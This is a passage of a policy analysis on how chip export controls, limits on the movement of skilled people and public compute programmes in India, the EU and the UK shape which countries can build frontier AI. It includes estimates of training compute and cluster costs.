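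Chinese developers believe compute limits them. Sources familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights, in November. The model is late partly because American companies have become better at preventing distillation, and a source said the remote-access rule could delay it into 2027. Both forecasts come from anonymous sources and concern a rule that is only a week old. Still, a company about to raise money has little reason to let people know that its next model will be late.

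### Training on Chinese chips

Until recently, almost nobody in China trained a large model on Chinese hardware. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, found that developers had trained over 90% of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 on Western chips. The first one trained entirely on Chinese chips appeared in January 2024. When DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, it couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. Huawei's software for programming its chips is much newer than Nvidia's and crashes more often.

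The best evidence that this has changed comes from Meituan, a Chinese delivery company. In June 2026 it said it had trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion weights, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, checked whether that was plausible. LongCat uses only about 48 billion of its weights for any one token, and Meituan trained it on 35 trillion tokens:

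6 × (48 × 10^9) × (35 × 10^12) ≈ 10^25 FLOP

Meituan said its chips had less than 80 gigabytes of memory, which suggests they were Huawei's older Ascend 910B or something similar. At 30% utilisation, 50,000 of them would need about three weeks to train the model without interruptions, or 33 days with a realistic allowance for failures and restarts. Cunningham concludes that the claim is feasible. The model is competent, about level with Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so it is stronger evidence that Chinese chips can complete a large training run than that they can produce a leading model.

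It is less clear how much the stronger Chinese models relied on Chinese chips. Huawei said its chips had contributed to training DeepSeek V4 but not at which stage. In a leaked talk with investors, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said the company had 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's latest. Cunningham considers that ratio fair for inference, and thinks that many chips could serve DeepSeek's customers and do much of the later refinement of its models. But for training a large model from scratch, he estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does the work of eight to ten of Huawei's Ascend chips. A White House adviser has accused Moonshot of having GB300s, which American law bars it from buying, so its Kimi K3 model may owe little to Chinese hardware.

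Cunningham estimates that Kimi K3's main training run took about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. A cluster of 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could do that in about 49 days, and the same number of GB300s in about five. Forty-nine days is tolerable for a single run, but the main run may be a fifth or less of the compute used to develop a model, with the rest spent on experiments. A team that waits ten times as long for every large experiment will learn much more slowly. If chip restrictions hurt Chinese developers, the greatest harm is probably this slower experimentation, which outsiders can't see.

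### The argument over the controls

Supporters of the controls can point out that Huawei is limited by a lack of HBM and of ASML's best machines, both of which the United States and its allies restrict. Epoch AI expects the gap in specified performance between Nvidia's best chip and Huawei's to grow from about 7-fold to 17.5-fold in 2027. Chinese companies have also paid one and a half to two times the normal price for smuggled chips and have rented clusters across South-East Asia, which they wouldn't do if Huawei's chips were good enough.

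Supporters also have a good answer to the seven-month gap. It measures the best model each country can build, but says nothing about how many copies each can run. The United States has about seven times as much compute on its territory as China. If AI agents do a growing share of research, programming and military planning, it can put far more of them to work, even if both countries have equally good models. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, transcribed by Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, senior senators from both parties treated Chinese access to American chips as a threat to national security. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, opposes selling China either powerful chips or the equipment to make them. (Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it gains if they have fewer chips.)

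The critics' best argument is that the controls help China's chip industry. Nvidia's Huang says they give Huawei a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Nvidia had about 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips before the controls and, by Huang's account, 50% in May 2025. The customers it lost now help pay for Huawei's next generation of chips. They also find the faults in Huawei's software, as American AI companies did for Nvidia. When the Chinese chipmaker CXMT went public in 2026, its shares rose almost 500% on the first day, and ByteDance agreed to buy $7 billion of its products. The United States also loses sales. Nvidia had sold almost $18 billion of H20s in China before Washington stopped it, and Huang argues that licensed sales preserve American influence there.

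Critics add that the controls haven't stopped China from producing some of the world's strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download. Osmonbekov's *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (2026) describes how Chinese companies have made up for missing chips with more efficient methods. They have also made up for them by distilling American models, which could undercut the chip controls, according to Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026).

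The Chinese government named hardware as a weakness in its 2017 AI plan, five years before the controls on AI chips, so the controls did not by themselves create China's chip drive. The government has since turned away Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to license, and it would have supported Huawei even without the controls. But companies such as ByteDance and Tencent preferred Nvidia, and the controls took that choice away. The controls therefore probably sped up Chinese chipmaking, though nobody has measured by how much, while also depriving it of the machines and memory it needs to grow.

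Much of the disagreement is about timing. If Epoch AI is right, Huawei can't come close to Nvidia's output before 2030, so the harm from having encouraged Huawei will mostly come in the 2030s. People who expect the decisive advances in AI within three years should readily accept that harm, but those who expect AI to spread through the economy over decades should worry more about losing the Chinese market and any sales Huawei might one day win in other countries.

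### Why the effect is hard to measure

Measuring the effect of the controls requires an estimate of how good Chinese models would be without them. Epoch AI's seven-month average gap doesn't provide one, because its data start in 2023, after the first controls, and so include no earlier gap for comparison. Money alone could also explain a lag of some months, since private investment in AI was 23 times as large in the United States as in China, according to The Next Web. The rules also changed almost every year, and Chinese companies had large stockpiles that softened their effect. Huawei obtained about $500 million worth of chip wafers from TSMC through a front company.

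Imitation makes the effect of the controls harder to measure. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what China achieves with its own compute, people and data from what it derives from the United States through means such as smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. A company that learns mainly by copying the leader will stay a fairly constant distance behind, whether it has many chips or few. A steady gap could therefore hide a large effect of the controls, which would appear only if American companies slowed down or managed to stop the copying.

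The remote-access rule offers a better test, because it affects some Chinese companies much more than others. Researchers could compare those that relied on rented chips abroad with those that own most of their chips at home:

effect of the rule ≈ (change in lag of companies that rented abroad) − (change in lag of the others)

Suppose that between late 2026 and late 2027 the renters went from six months behind the American frontier to ten, and the others from eight months to nine. The rule would then have set the renters back about three months, since whatever slowed everybody would have affected both groups. But American companies tightened their defences against distillation at about the same time, which will distort the result if the renters also distilled more. There are also only a few companies to compare, and those that lose access to chips abroad may rent them from rivals at home.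 Developers in Europe would make another comparison, because they can buy Nvidia's chips freely. If they trail American companies by as much as Chinese ones do, something other than chips must explain much of the gap. Both comparisons require figures for each company's compute use, and Corvino suspects that Chinese developers understate theirs, both to seem efficient and to avoid questions about where the chips came from.

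## How do limits on the movement of skilled people shape who can build AI?

A company that gets enough chips still needs people who can use them, and governments restrict the movement of those people too. AI researchers, who design and train models, publish much of what they know. Most of that knowledge applies to any large cluster, so a researcher who moves to another country can be productive within weeks. Chip engineers develop chips, the factories that make them and the machines in those factories. Their knowledge is narrower, and they write less of it down. An engineer may spend years learning why one step of one process ruins wafers, and that knowledge is of little use except to a company attempting a similar process.

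Governments can stop these people from entering a country, from leaving one, or from doing certain kinds of work.

| Rule | What it limits | Whom it mainly affects | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions | Entry | Researchers and engineers hired from abroad | Courts have blocked it, and a permanent version is pending |
| US bar on supporting advanced Chinese chipmaking | Work | Chip engineers | In force since October 2022, narrower since 2023 |
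| US "deemed export" rule | Work | Chip engineers | In force |
| Chinese travel approvals | Exit | AI founders, executives and senior engineers | Known only from press reports |
| Chinese exit bans for technology violations | Exit | Anyone who breaks technology trade rules | In force since September 2026 |
| Taiwanese and South Korean core-technology laws | Work, and some travel | Chip engineers | In force |
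| Dutch screening of foreign researchers | Work | University researchers | Draft law, published in 2025 |

### The American visa fee and the Chinese K visa

American technology companies hire many of their foreign graduates on the H-1B visa, which lasts three to six years. Congress allows 65,000 new visas a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees. Employers used to pay between $2,000 and $5,000 in fees per visa. The White House's *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2025) added $100,000 to these fees for twelve months from 21 September 2025. According to Pavithran's *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order*, the increase generally did not apply to ordinary renewals or to foreigners already in the United States on student visas, who make up a large share of new H-1B holders.

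Spread over a three-year visa, the fee comes to about $33,000 a year. That would add 22% to the cost of an engineer on $150,000 but only 3% to the cost of a researcher on $1 million. The best-known researchers can also apply for an O-1 visa, which is for people of "extraordinary ability" and has no annual cap. So the fee deters start-ups from hiring competent engineers much more than it deters OpenAI or Google from hiring top researchers.

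Few employers have paid the $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas. By late February 2026, about 70 had paid it, on 85 applications, according to court filings cited in Reuters' *US proposes upping H-1B visa fee to more than $100,000* (2026). In June, a federal judge in Massachusetts, Leo Sorokin, ruled for 20 states that had challenged the fee, which he considered an unlawful tax, according to CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*. *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling* (Raymond, 2026) reported in July that the government had failed to get that ruling suspended. President Trump nevertheless extended the order imposing the fee in September for another year. A judge in California has since thrown out the policies federal agencies wrote to implement the order, because the agencies skipped required procedures, according to Law360's *Calif.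 Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies*. The US Chamber of Commerce lost a separate challenge in Washington, D.C., and appealed.

A permanent fee may matter more than the original one. The Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposes $103,265 for every petition that counts towards the annual cap. Universities and non-profit research institutes are outside the cap, so they would not pay the fee. But a Chinese or Indian student who finishes a doctorate in California and joins an AI company there would normally count towards the cap, so the new fee would apply to many of the people whom the 2025 order did not cover. The department describes the money as a contribution to the cost of running the immigration system. Opponents of the existing fee argue that the department can't raise revenue without permission from Congress, and they could amend their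 lawsuits to cover the new one. Officials could make the rule final by the end of 2026.

H-1B registrations fell from 794,000 in 2023 to about 344,000 in 2025, but this drop doesn't show the fee's effect, because employers registered in March 2025, six months before the fee existed. A change in 2024 had also removed the advantage of entering the same person several times. The 2025 figure is still four times the number of visas.

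China has made entry easier. Its K visa, for young foreign graduates in science and technology, opened on 1 October 2025 and doesn't require sponsorship by an employer in China. Chinese officials had announced it in August, before the American fee, so it wasn't a response to that fee, though the timing helped. Many Chinese graduates, who were struggling to find work, complained about it online. The visa makes it easier for AI researchers to move to China, but a Chinese employer will probably have fewer good chips than an American one, which is a bigger obstacle.

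### Limits on what engineers may work on

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced its first AI chip controls in October 2022, it also began requiring "US persons" to get a licence before supporting the production of advanced chips in China, even if every product involved was foreign. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, and anyone in the United States. The rule defined advanced chips by their manufacturing process. Logic chips, for example, counted as advanced if they were made at 14 or 16 nanometres or below.

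The rule had effects within days. ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China, and American equipment makers pulled engineers out of Chinese memory chip factories. The Wall Street Journal counted 43 American citizens in senior posts at 16 listed Chinese chip companies, who now had to consider whether to give up their jobs or their citizenship. Gerald Yin, the founder of the chip equipment maker AMEC, gave up his American citizenship and kept his job. In October 2023 BIS exempted individuals who work for companies based in the United States or in many allied countries, because those companies are subject to export controls of their own. The rule now mostly affects Americans who work for Chinese companies.

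The deemed-export rule is much older and applies inside the United States. If an engineer in California explains a controlled manufacturing process to a Chinese colleague on an H-1B visa, American law treats the explanation as an export to China, and the employer may need a licence. The rule exempts permanent residents and refugees. It also exempts published information and basic research that a university intends to publish.

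These exemptions leave AI researchers largely unrestricted. A lecture on how to train a language model is not a controlled export, and a Chinese citizen can work on most American models without a licence. Chip engineers face more restrictions because manufacturing know-how is often both secret and controlled. However, when BIS tightened its controls in 2023, it exempted deemed exports from the new licence requirement for AI chip technology and asked companies whether that exemption should stay. American chip designers employ many foreign engineers, and requiring a licence for each would have slowed the companies the controls were meant to protect.

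### China's exit controls

China's limits fall more heavily on AI researchers. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, Bloomberg reported on 28 September 2026 that officials had been restricting foreign travel since the start of the year by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Officials had now also begun requiring the spouses and children of some executives at AI and chip companies to get permission for even short trips abroad. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and the government has published no list or criteria, so outsiders can't tell how many people the restrictions cover.

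A separate set of published rules took effect on 15 September. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) says that citizens who endanger national security by committing crimes abroad may have to stay in China for six months to three years after they return. The government can also bar people from leaving if they break technology export or import rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) says that suspicion of such a violation is enough for a ban. China's internet regulator has told the public that ordinary travellers have nothing to fear. Researchers who discuss unpublished work with foreign colleagues may still worry, because it isn't obvious when a conversation counts as a technology export.

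Officials were reacting partly to Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese roots that had moved to Singapore and agreed to sell to Meta for about $2 billion. China blocked the deal in April 2026. Exit controls would have made it harder for the founders to move. But Bloomberg points out that young researchers with international ambitions may now leave early in their careers, before the government considers them important enough to keep.

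### Protecting chip know-how in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands

Taiwan amended its National Security Act in 2022 so that passing "national core key technologies" to China or other hostile forces carries five to twelve years in prison. The list includes chip processes at 14 nanometres and below. People who work on such technologies with government funding need approval to travel to China. In August 2025 prosecutors charged three former TSMC employees over the company's 2-nanometre process, then its newest. The alleged beneficiary was Tokyo Electron, a Japanese equipment maker that supplies TSMC and that one of the three had joined.

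South Korea raised its penalties for leaking technology abroad in July 2025. Anyone who leaks a core technology now faces at least three years in prison and a fine of up to 6.5 billion won (more than $4 million). In December 2025 prosecutors charged ten people, including former Samsung managers and engineers, over memory technology that had reached CXMT, the Chinese company on which Huawei's future supply of high-bandwidth memory largely depends. The prosecutors alleged that one engineer had copied hundreds of manufacturing steps by hand, which a search of laptops would not have detected.

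In 2025 the Dutch government published a draft law to screen researchers from outside the European Union before they work on sensitive technologies at Dutch universities. Courts can already punish leaks, and in July 2025 one sentenced a former ASML employee to three years in prison for passing chip information to Russia.

In the most consequential case, Reuters reported that December that a team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, a type the Netherlands has never licensed for export to China. The prototype produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for that. Some recruits had received signing bonuses of several hundred thousand dollars. Even when the threat of punishment in court keeps engineers from taking files, they still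 remember which approaches failed.

### Where AI researchers train and work

The usual starting point for data on AI researchers is the Global AI Talent Tracker, which the Paulson Institute's think tank MacroPolo first published in 2020. It sampled researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and recorded where they took their first degree (a rough proxy for where they come from) and where they worked. The table combines figures from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) with one from KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

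| Share of sampled researchers | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | Nearly half |
| Working at US institutions | 59% | 42% |
| Working at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% |
| First degree in China, among those working in the US | 27% | 38% |

Multiplying the second row by the fourth gives the share of all these researchers who came from China and worked in the United States:

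2019: 0.59 × 0.27 ≈ 16%

2022: 0.42 × 0.38 ≈ 16%

The American share of the world's top researchers fell as more Chinese researchers stayed in China, but the number of Chinese researchers in the United States did not fall. In 2019 more than half of the researchers from China worked in the United States, and by 2022 only about a third did. These figures are now four years old, and the conference they come from grew a lot between 2019 and 2022, so they are a better guide to that period than to 2026.

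Sheehan and Zhuang followed up the 2019 sample of 675 researchers, 100 of whom had earned their first degree in China and worked at American institutions. By late 2025, 87 of those 100 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. With a sample this small, the true rate of staying could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 92%. This is close to the older figure from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, whose *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I* reports that nine in ten Chinese students who completed AI doctorates in the United States through 2018 stayed for at least five years.

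The 87 researchers stayed in the United States even though, from 2018, the government restricted student visas and prosecuted a number of Chinese-born scientists in cases that often failed. In a 2021 survey, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the government. Studies covering other disciplines found that departures to China rose sharply over the same period. AI researchers may have been less willing to leave because their best opportunities were in the United States.

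In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the careers of the people who wrote the Chinese company's first five papers. Of the 201 whose employers and universities they could identify, 111 had never worked or studied outside China, and 49 had spent some time at an American institution. Their update, published by the Hoover Institution in June 2026, covers seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 53.5% had careers only in China. Among those who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China.

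Zegart and Johnston's sample can't establish their conclusion that the United States trains researchers who then leave, because it contains only people who worked on a Chinese company's papers. That leaves out nearly everyone who went to America and stayed. Suppose 1,000 Chinese researchers move to the United States and 100 return. A study of Chinese companies would find only the 100, and might report that almost all of the American-trained staff had come home, although 90% of the original group had not. The Carnegie researchers measured retention the right way, by starting with people in the United States and following them over time.

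The DeepSeek data may also confuse researchers who share a name, as many Chinese researchers do. The data come from OpenAlex, a catalogue that uses software to match papers to authors. The 2025 study lists Wenfeng Liang among researchers who moved back and forth between China and the United States, but the Wenfeng Liang who founded DeepSeek studied in Hangzhou and made his career in China. The study also places some DeepSeek authors at a children's hospital in Boston and at a drug company. Of the 49 people with American experience, 31 had only one year of it, and a single paper by someone with the same name would produce the same record. If such errors are common, even more of DeepSeek's staff are home-grown than the study reports.

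Still, only ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers had careers entirely in China, compared with more than half of the larger group. Unless this difference also comes from mixing up people with the same name, foreign experience is more common among DeepSeek's core researchers than among its other researchers.

### Departures from India, Europe and Africa

India loses a larger share of its top AI researchers than China does. In MacroPolo's 2019 data, nearly all top researchers with a first degree from India had left the country, while in its 2022 data about a fifth had stayed. American companies may increasingly hire engineers where they live if those engineers can't move to the United States. Pavithran reports that Alphabet and other large users of the H-1B visa have moved to expand in India as the rules tighten.

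Europe produced 17% of the researchers sampled in 2019 but employed only 10%. American institutions employed 59% of the sample, and 11% of their researchers had European first degrees. That is about 6.5% of the whole sample, so nearly four in ten researchers with European first degrees were working in the United States. Europeans are free to buy Nvidia's chips and have well-funded universities, which suggests that removing legal barriers isn't enough to keep researchers.

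African researchers are too few to show up in MacroPolo's headline figures, but their difficulty getting visas, even for short visits, is better documented. In 2018 around a hundred researchers due to attend a workshop for Black AI researchers in Montreal couldn't get Canadian visas, or couldn't get them in time. ICLR, a leading AI conference, met in Kigali in 2023, partly so that African researchers could attend. Most of those who stay in Africa lack computing power. A survey by Zindi, a network of African data scientists, and the UN Development Programme found that only 5% of the continent's AI practitioners had the compute they needed.

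### Researchers follow chips, and chips need engineers

A researcher without chips can't test many ideas. If a national cluster of 1,000 H100s served 200 researchers, each would have five. If OpenAI set aside for experiments a tenth of the 1.7 million H100 equivalents it had at the end of 2025, and 2,000 researchers shared them, each would have 85. An experiment that takes the OpenAI researcher a day would take a researcher using the national cluster 17 days.

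Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed tested whether this affects who does research. In *The De-democratization of AI* (2020), they used 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences to compare publication after 2012, when neural networks began to need large amounts of computing, with what earlier trends would have predicted. Large technology companies and elite universities published more than expected, and lower-ranked universities published less. The share of new AI PhDs in North America who went into industry also rose, from about 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020. Chips don't fully explain this shift, because companies also pay far more than universities. Among the 87 researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's follow-up who stayed in the United States, 41 now work for companies and 40 are professors.

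Yang Zhilin earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, then returned to China and founded Moonshot AI in 2023. The company still relies heavily on chips located abroad. Yang's return brought a researcher back to China, but not the computing power that an American employer could have offered.

Chips and factories are also useless without engineers. In 2023 TSMC postponed production at its first Arizona factory from 2024 to 2025, saying it couldn't find enough workers experienced in installing the machines, and it brought in technicians from Taiwan. Arizona's construction unions disputed the shortage and accused TSMC of looking for cheaper labour. Either way, a country that subsidises new fabs but makes visas scarce makes those fabs harder to staff.

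### Does restricting people protect a lead?

*How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (2020), by the Wharton economist Britta Glennon, studies what American companies do when they can't get H-1B visas. It uses a steep cut in the visa cap in 2004 and the later lotteries for visas, neither of which companies could control. For each visa they failed to get, multinationals hired about 0.4 extra people abroad, and the most international of them hired about 0.9. Much of this hiring was in Canada, India and China. The companies kept the workers, but the host countries gained their skills, their taxes and any start-ups that followed. The data predate the AI boom and cover all kinds of skilled work, so the ratios may not hold for AI workers.

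If the United States had refused entry to all 100 AI researchers from China in the Carnegie data, it would have lost the 87 who stayed in order to prevent ten from taking American training to China. Most of the 100 would presumably have worked in China instead, so China would have gained researchers, though less well-trained ones. By this rough calculation, refusing them all would be justified only if each returnee were worth about nine people who stay. Yang might be, but officials can't tell which student visa applicants will found a company like Moonshot. The next Yang may not need to leave China, since more than half of the researchers on DeepSeek's papers never did.

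The case for restricting chip engineers is stronger. Few people know how to build an extreme ultraviolet machine, each of them can save a rival years of work, and the knowledge is hard to get any other way. The Shenzhen prototype and the CXMT prosecutions are evidence that engineers' moves to rivals matter and that the laws have not stopped them. A rule against working for a particular kind of factory is also much narrower than a rule against entering a country. Engineers can still take any other job, so the rule is less likely to drive them away.

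China's exit controls are too new for there to be any data on their effects. They will probably keep some senior people at home who would otherwise have left. They also give Chinese researchers in America a new reason not to go back, since anyone who returns and succeeds may need official permission to leave again. Yang returned before the controls existed. If the number of returnees falls over the next few years, part of the United States' retention rate will be due to China's controls.

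## How can countries without leading chips get access to compute?

Most governments that want AI researchers to stay or come home can't make the chips those researchers need. They can buy or subsidise American chips, negotiate with Washington for a bigger supply, use Chinese hardware and models, or share facilities with other countries. Some combine these options. India, for instance, subsidises chips at home and has joined an American-led supply-chain group.

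### Public programmes, and how many of their chips are working

The IndiaAI Mission, which has a five-year budget of Rs 10,372 crore (about $1.1 billion), provides computing power mostly by subsidising rented chips rather than buying them. Private cloud companies bid to supply computing time, and the lowest bid for each type of chip sets the price. The government pays up to 40% of the bill for approved start-ups, researchers and public bodies, as ministers told the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of parliament. Renting an H100 chip costs around Rs 140 ($1.50) an hour before the subsidy, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026).

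In March 2026 a minister said the IndiaAI Mission had "onboarded" 38,231 GPUs, meaning that companies had agreed to offer them, as IANS's *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,000 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026) reported. Press figures collected by the website veda.ng show that providers had committed 33,099 chips and officials had assigned 12,638 of them, but users were running work on only 7,418, or 22% of those committed. telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) attributes the low use to slow deployment, slow allocation and users' lack of money. Founders also complain of uncertain renewals and a seven-day limit on some leases, according to Outlook Respawn's *India GPU rental market grows as AI compute access lags* (2026). Another reply to the Rajya Sabha disclosed that 14,461 of the 18,693 chips companies offered in the first round were already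 installed, so at first the mission mainly made existing chips cheaper to use.

By August the government had approved 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The full 38,231 chips could supply that in ten days. The total probably leaves out the biggest users, because the start-up Sarvam AI alone reportedly got 4,096 H100s for six months, or about 18 million GPU-hours. The state covered 40% of Sarvam's Rs 247 crore ($26 million) bill in exchange for debt that may convert into a stake of 1% to 2%. Sarvam has since released a model with 105 billion weights.

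Officials now want to guarantee demand. In the latest round, for 10,000 more chips, the government will buy five years of computing time in advance and pass it on to users. At the average price of Rs 115 an hour, that would cost about Rs 5,000 crore, almost half of the mission's budget. Officials also plan to let providers sell spare capacity abroad because, one told Business Standard, "there is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now".

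The European Union has put more machines into service. Its AI factories are supercomputers with support staff who help researchers and smaller companies use them. Nineteen are open or in preparation, and the EU and participating countries have committed more than €2.6 billion to them and their "antennas", according to EU Reporter. An antenna gives a country without a suitable machine remote access to one elsewhere. The largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips and ranked fifth in the world in November 2026, according to *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) by EuroHPC JU, the joint body through which European countries buy supercomputers.

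The gigafactories are much larger and don't yet exist. In July 2026 EuroHPC invited bids for four sites with at least 75,000 chips each and three with at least 100,000 each, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). That makes at least 600,000 chips. EuroHPC planned to choose the winners in early 2027 and have the sites running within 18 months, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that nobody had bid by late October and that the Commission had moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December. Consortia often file at the last minute, so the lack of bids three weeks before the original deadline is weak evidence that companies aren't interested.

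Companies must provide most of the advertised €30 billion for the EU's AI gigafactories. The EU promises to buy computing time worth up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and member states must at least match that. The EU has committed only €1 billion so far, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026). Another €4 billion depends on its next long-term budget. Smaller countries can take part on these terms. Portugal's bid for a site at Sines comes with up to €200 million for computing time, which EuroHPC would match, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026).

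Britain's AI Research Resource gives researchers and start-ups free time on two clusters. Isambard-AI in Bristol has 5,448 Nvidia chips, and Dawn in Cambridge has 1,024 Intel chips. The government wants twenty times the capacity by 2030. In April 2026, however, a minister said in an answer published on Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that neither cluster had grown since July 2025. The University of Cambridge had promised in *Government funding boost for Cambridge supercomputer* a £36 million, sixfold increase at Cambridge by that spring.

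| Programme | Chips announced | Chips in place |
|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI Mission | 38,231, with 10,000 more out to bid | About 17,300 installed by mid-2025; 7,418 in use by early 2026 |
| EU AI factories | 19 sites | About 24,000 in the largest |
| EU gigafactories | At least 600,000 | None |
| UK AI Research Resource | Twenty times current capacity by 2030 | About 6,500 in April 2026 |

The installed figure for India comes from Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*.

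*Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026) argues against public spending on compute. Sahdev's reasons are that compute is the only input to AI that gets cheaper without public help, and that a chip is nearly worthless within about eight years, whereas nobody else will collect data in India's many languages if India doesn't. The cost of reaching a given level of AI capability does fall quickly, but a team that needs chips this year can't wait for next year's prices, and the memory shortage of 2026 made hardware more expensive. The idle chips are better evidence for Sahdev's view than the price trend is.

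Open Future fears that public money for Europe's AI gigafactories will strengthen the American companies on which Europe wants to depend less. The tender lets hyperscalers serve as anchor customers, and the services they sell from a gigafactory may be exempt from the tender's sovereignty conditions. The chips will also be foreign. In *AI Chips and Systems for EU Compute Infrastructure* (2026), Marco Ceccarelli, a Commission official, puts Europe's dependence on outside suppliers of AI technology at about 100%. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, according to eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories*. The EU responds that large customers make the sites affordable while European demand grows, and that public bodies get a guaranteed share of the computing time. Bidders that start with a few big customers must also show how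 they will find others. How much sovereignty Europe gets will depend largely on how strictly EuroHPC enforces this requirement.

### What 10,000 chips cost and what they can do

Suppose a government wants to own 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, each rated at about two and a half times the speed of an H100. The gigafactory plans imply a price of about €50,000 per chip (€30 billion for 600,000), including servers, networks and buildings. Isambard-AI cost a similar amount, £41,000 per chip, based on the total of around £225 million given by Zigzag Digital Associates (2025). The running costs below are rough assumptions.

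| Item | Assumption | Cost over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers, network and building | €50,000 per chip | €500 million |
| Electricity | 20 megawatts at €0.10 per kilowatt-hour | €88 million |
| Maintenance | 5% of the purchase price a year | €125 million |
| Staff | 50 people at €100,000 a year | €25 million |
| Total | | €738 million |

Electricity is a surprisingly small part of this. Prices in the EU can be two or three times those in the United States and China, as McNeil (2026), in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, reports, but halving the price would save only 6% of the total. Leaving the chips idle costs much more:

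cost per useful H100e-hour = €738 million ÷ (25,000 H100e × 43,800 hours × share of time in use)

An H100e-hour costs €0.67 if the cluster is always busy and €3.06 if it is busy 22% of the time, as in India. The Indian bidders' price for an H100 comes to about €1.29 an hour, so this cluster would have to be busy 52% of the time to match it. Prices in most other places are higher, so the cluster could match them while being busy less often, but a ministry that can't keep its cluster busy half the time should probably rent.

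When training at 40% utilisation, 25,000 H100e perform 10^19 FLOP per second, so a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 116 days. The cluster could repeat Kimi K3's main training run (about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP) in 28 days. If experiments and failed attempts used another four times that compute, the whole project would take about five months. A mid-sized state could therefore afford the compute for a model of that class. It would also need a team that already knew how to build one, and nobody else could use the cluster during those five months.

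Running a model takes about two operations per active weight for each token, a third of what training takes:

inference FLOP ≈ 2 × active weights × tokens

For a model with 48 billion active weights, like Meituan's LongCat 2.0, that is roughly 10^11 FLOP per token. Chips run further below their peak speed in inference, so this estimate assumes they reach 10% of it. The cluster would then process about 26 million tokens a second, or 2.2 trillion a day. If a question and its answer take 1,000 tokens, the cluster could give 2.2 billion answers a day, far more than a country of ten million people would ask for. But an AI agent on a long task can use a thousand times as many tokens, and the cluster could complete only about 2.2 million such tasks a day. If agents become as common as chatbots, 10,000 chips will barely be enough even for a small country.

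### Deals with Washington

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia want far more chips than a public research programme could use, and they need an American licence for every advanced one. Both got their biggest promises during President Trump's visit in May 2025. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement under which the Emirates could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for the Emirati company G42 and the rest mostly for American companies operating there. The plans included a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Nvidia said it would sell 18,000 Blackwell chips to Humain, a new Saudi state-backed company, as the start of a much larger order.

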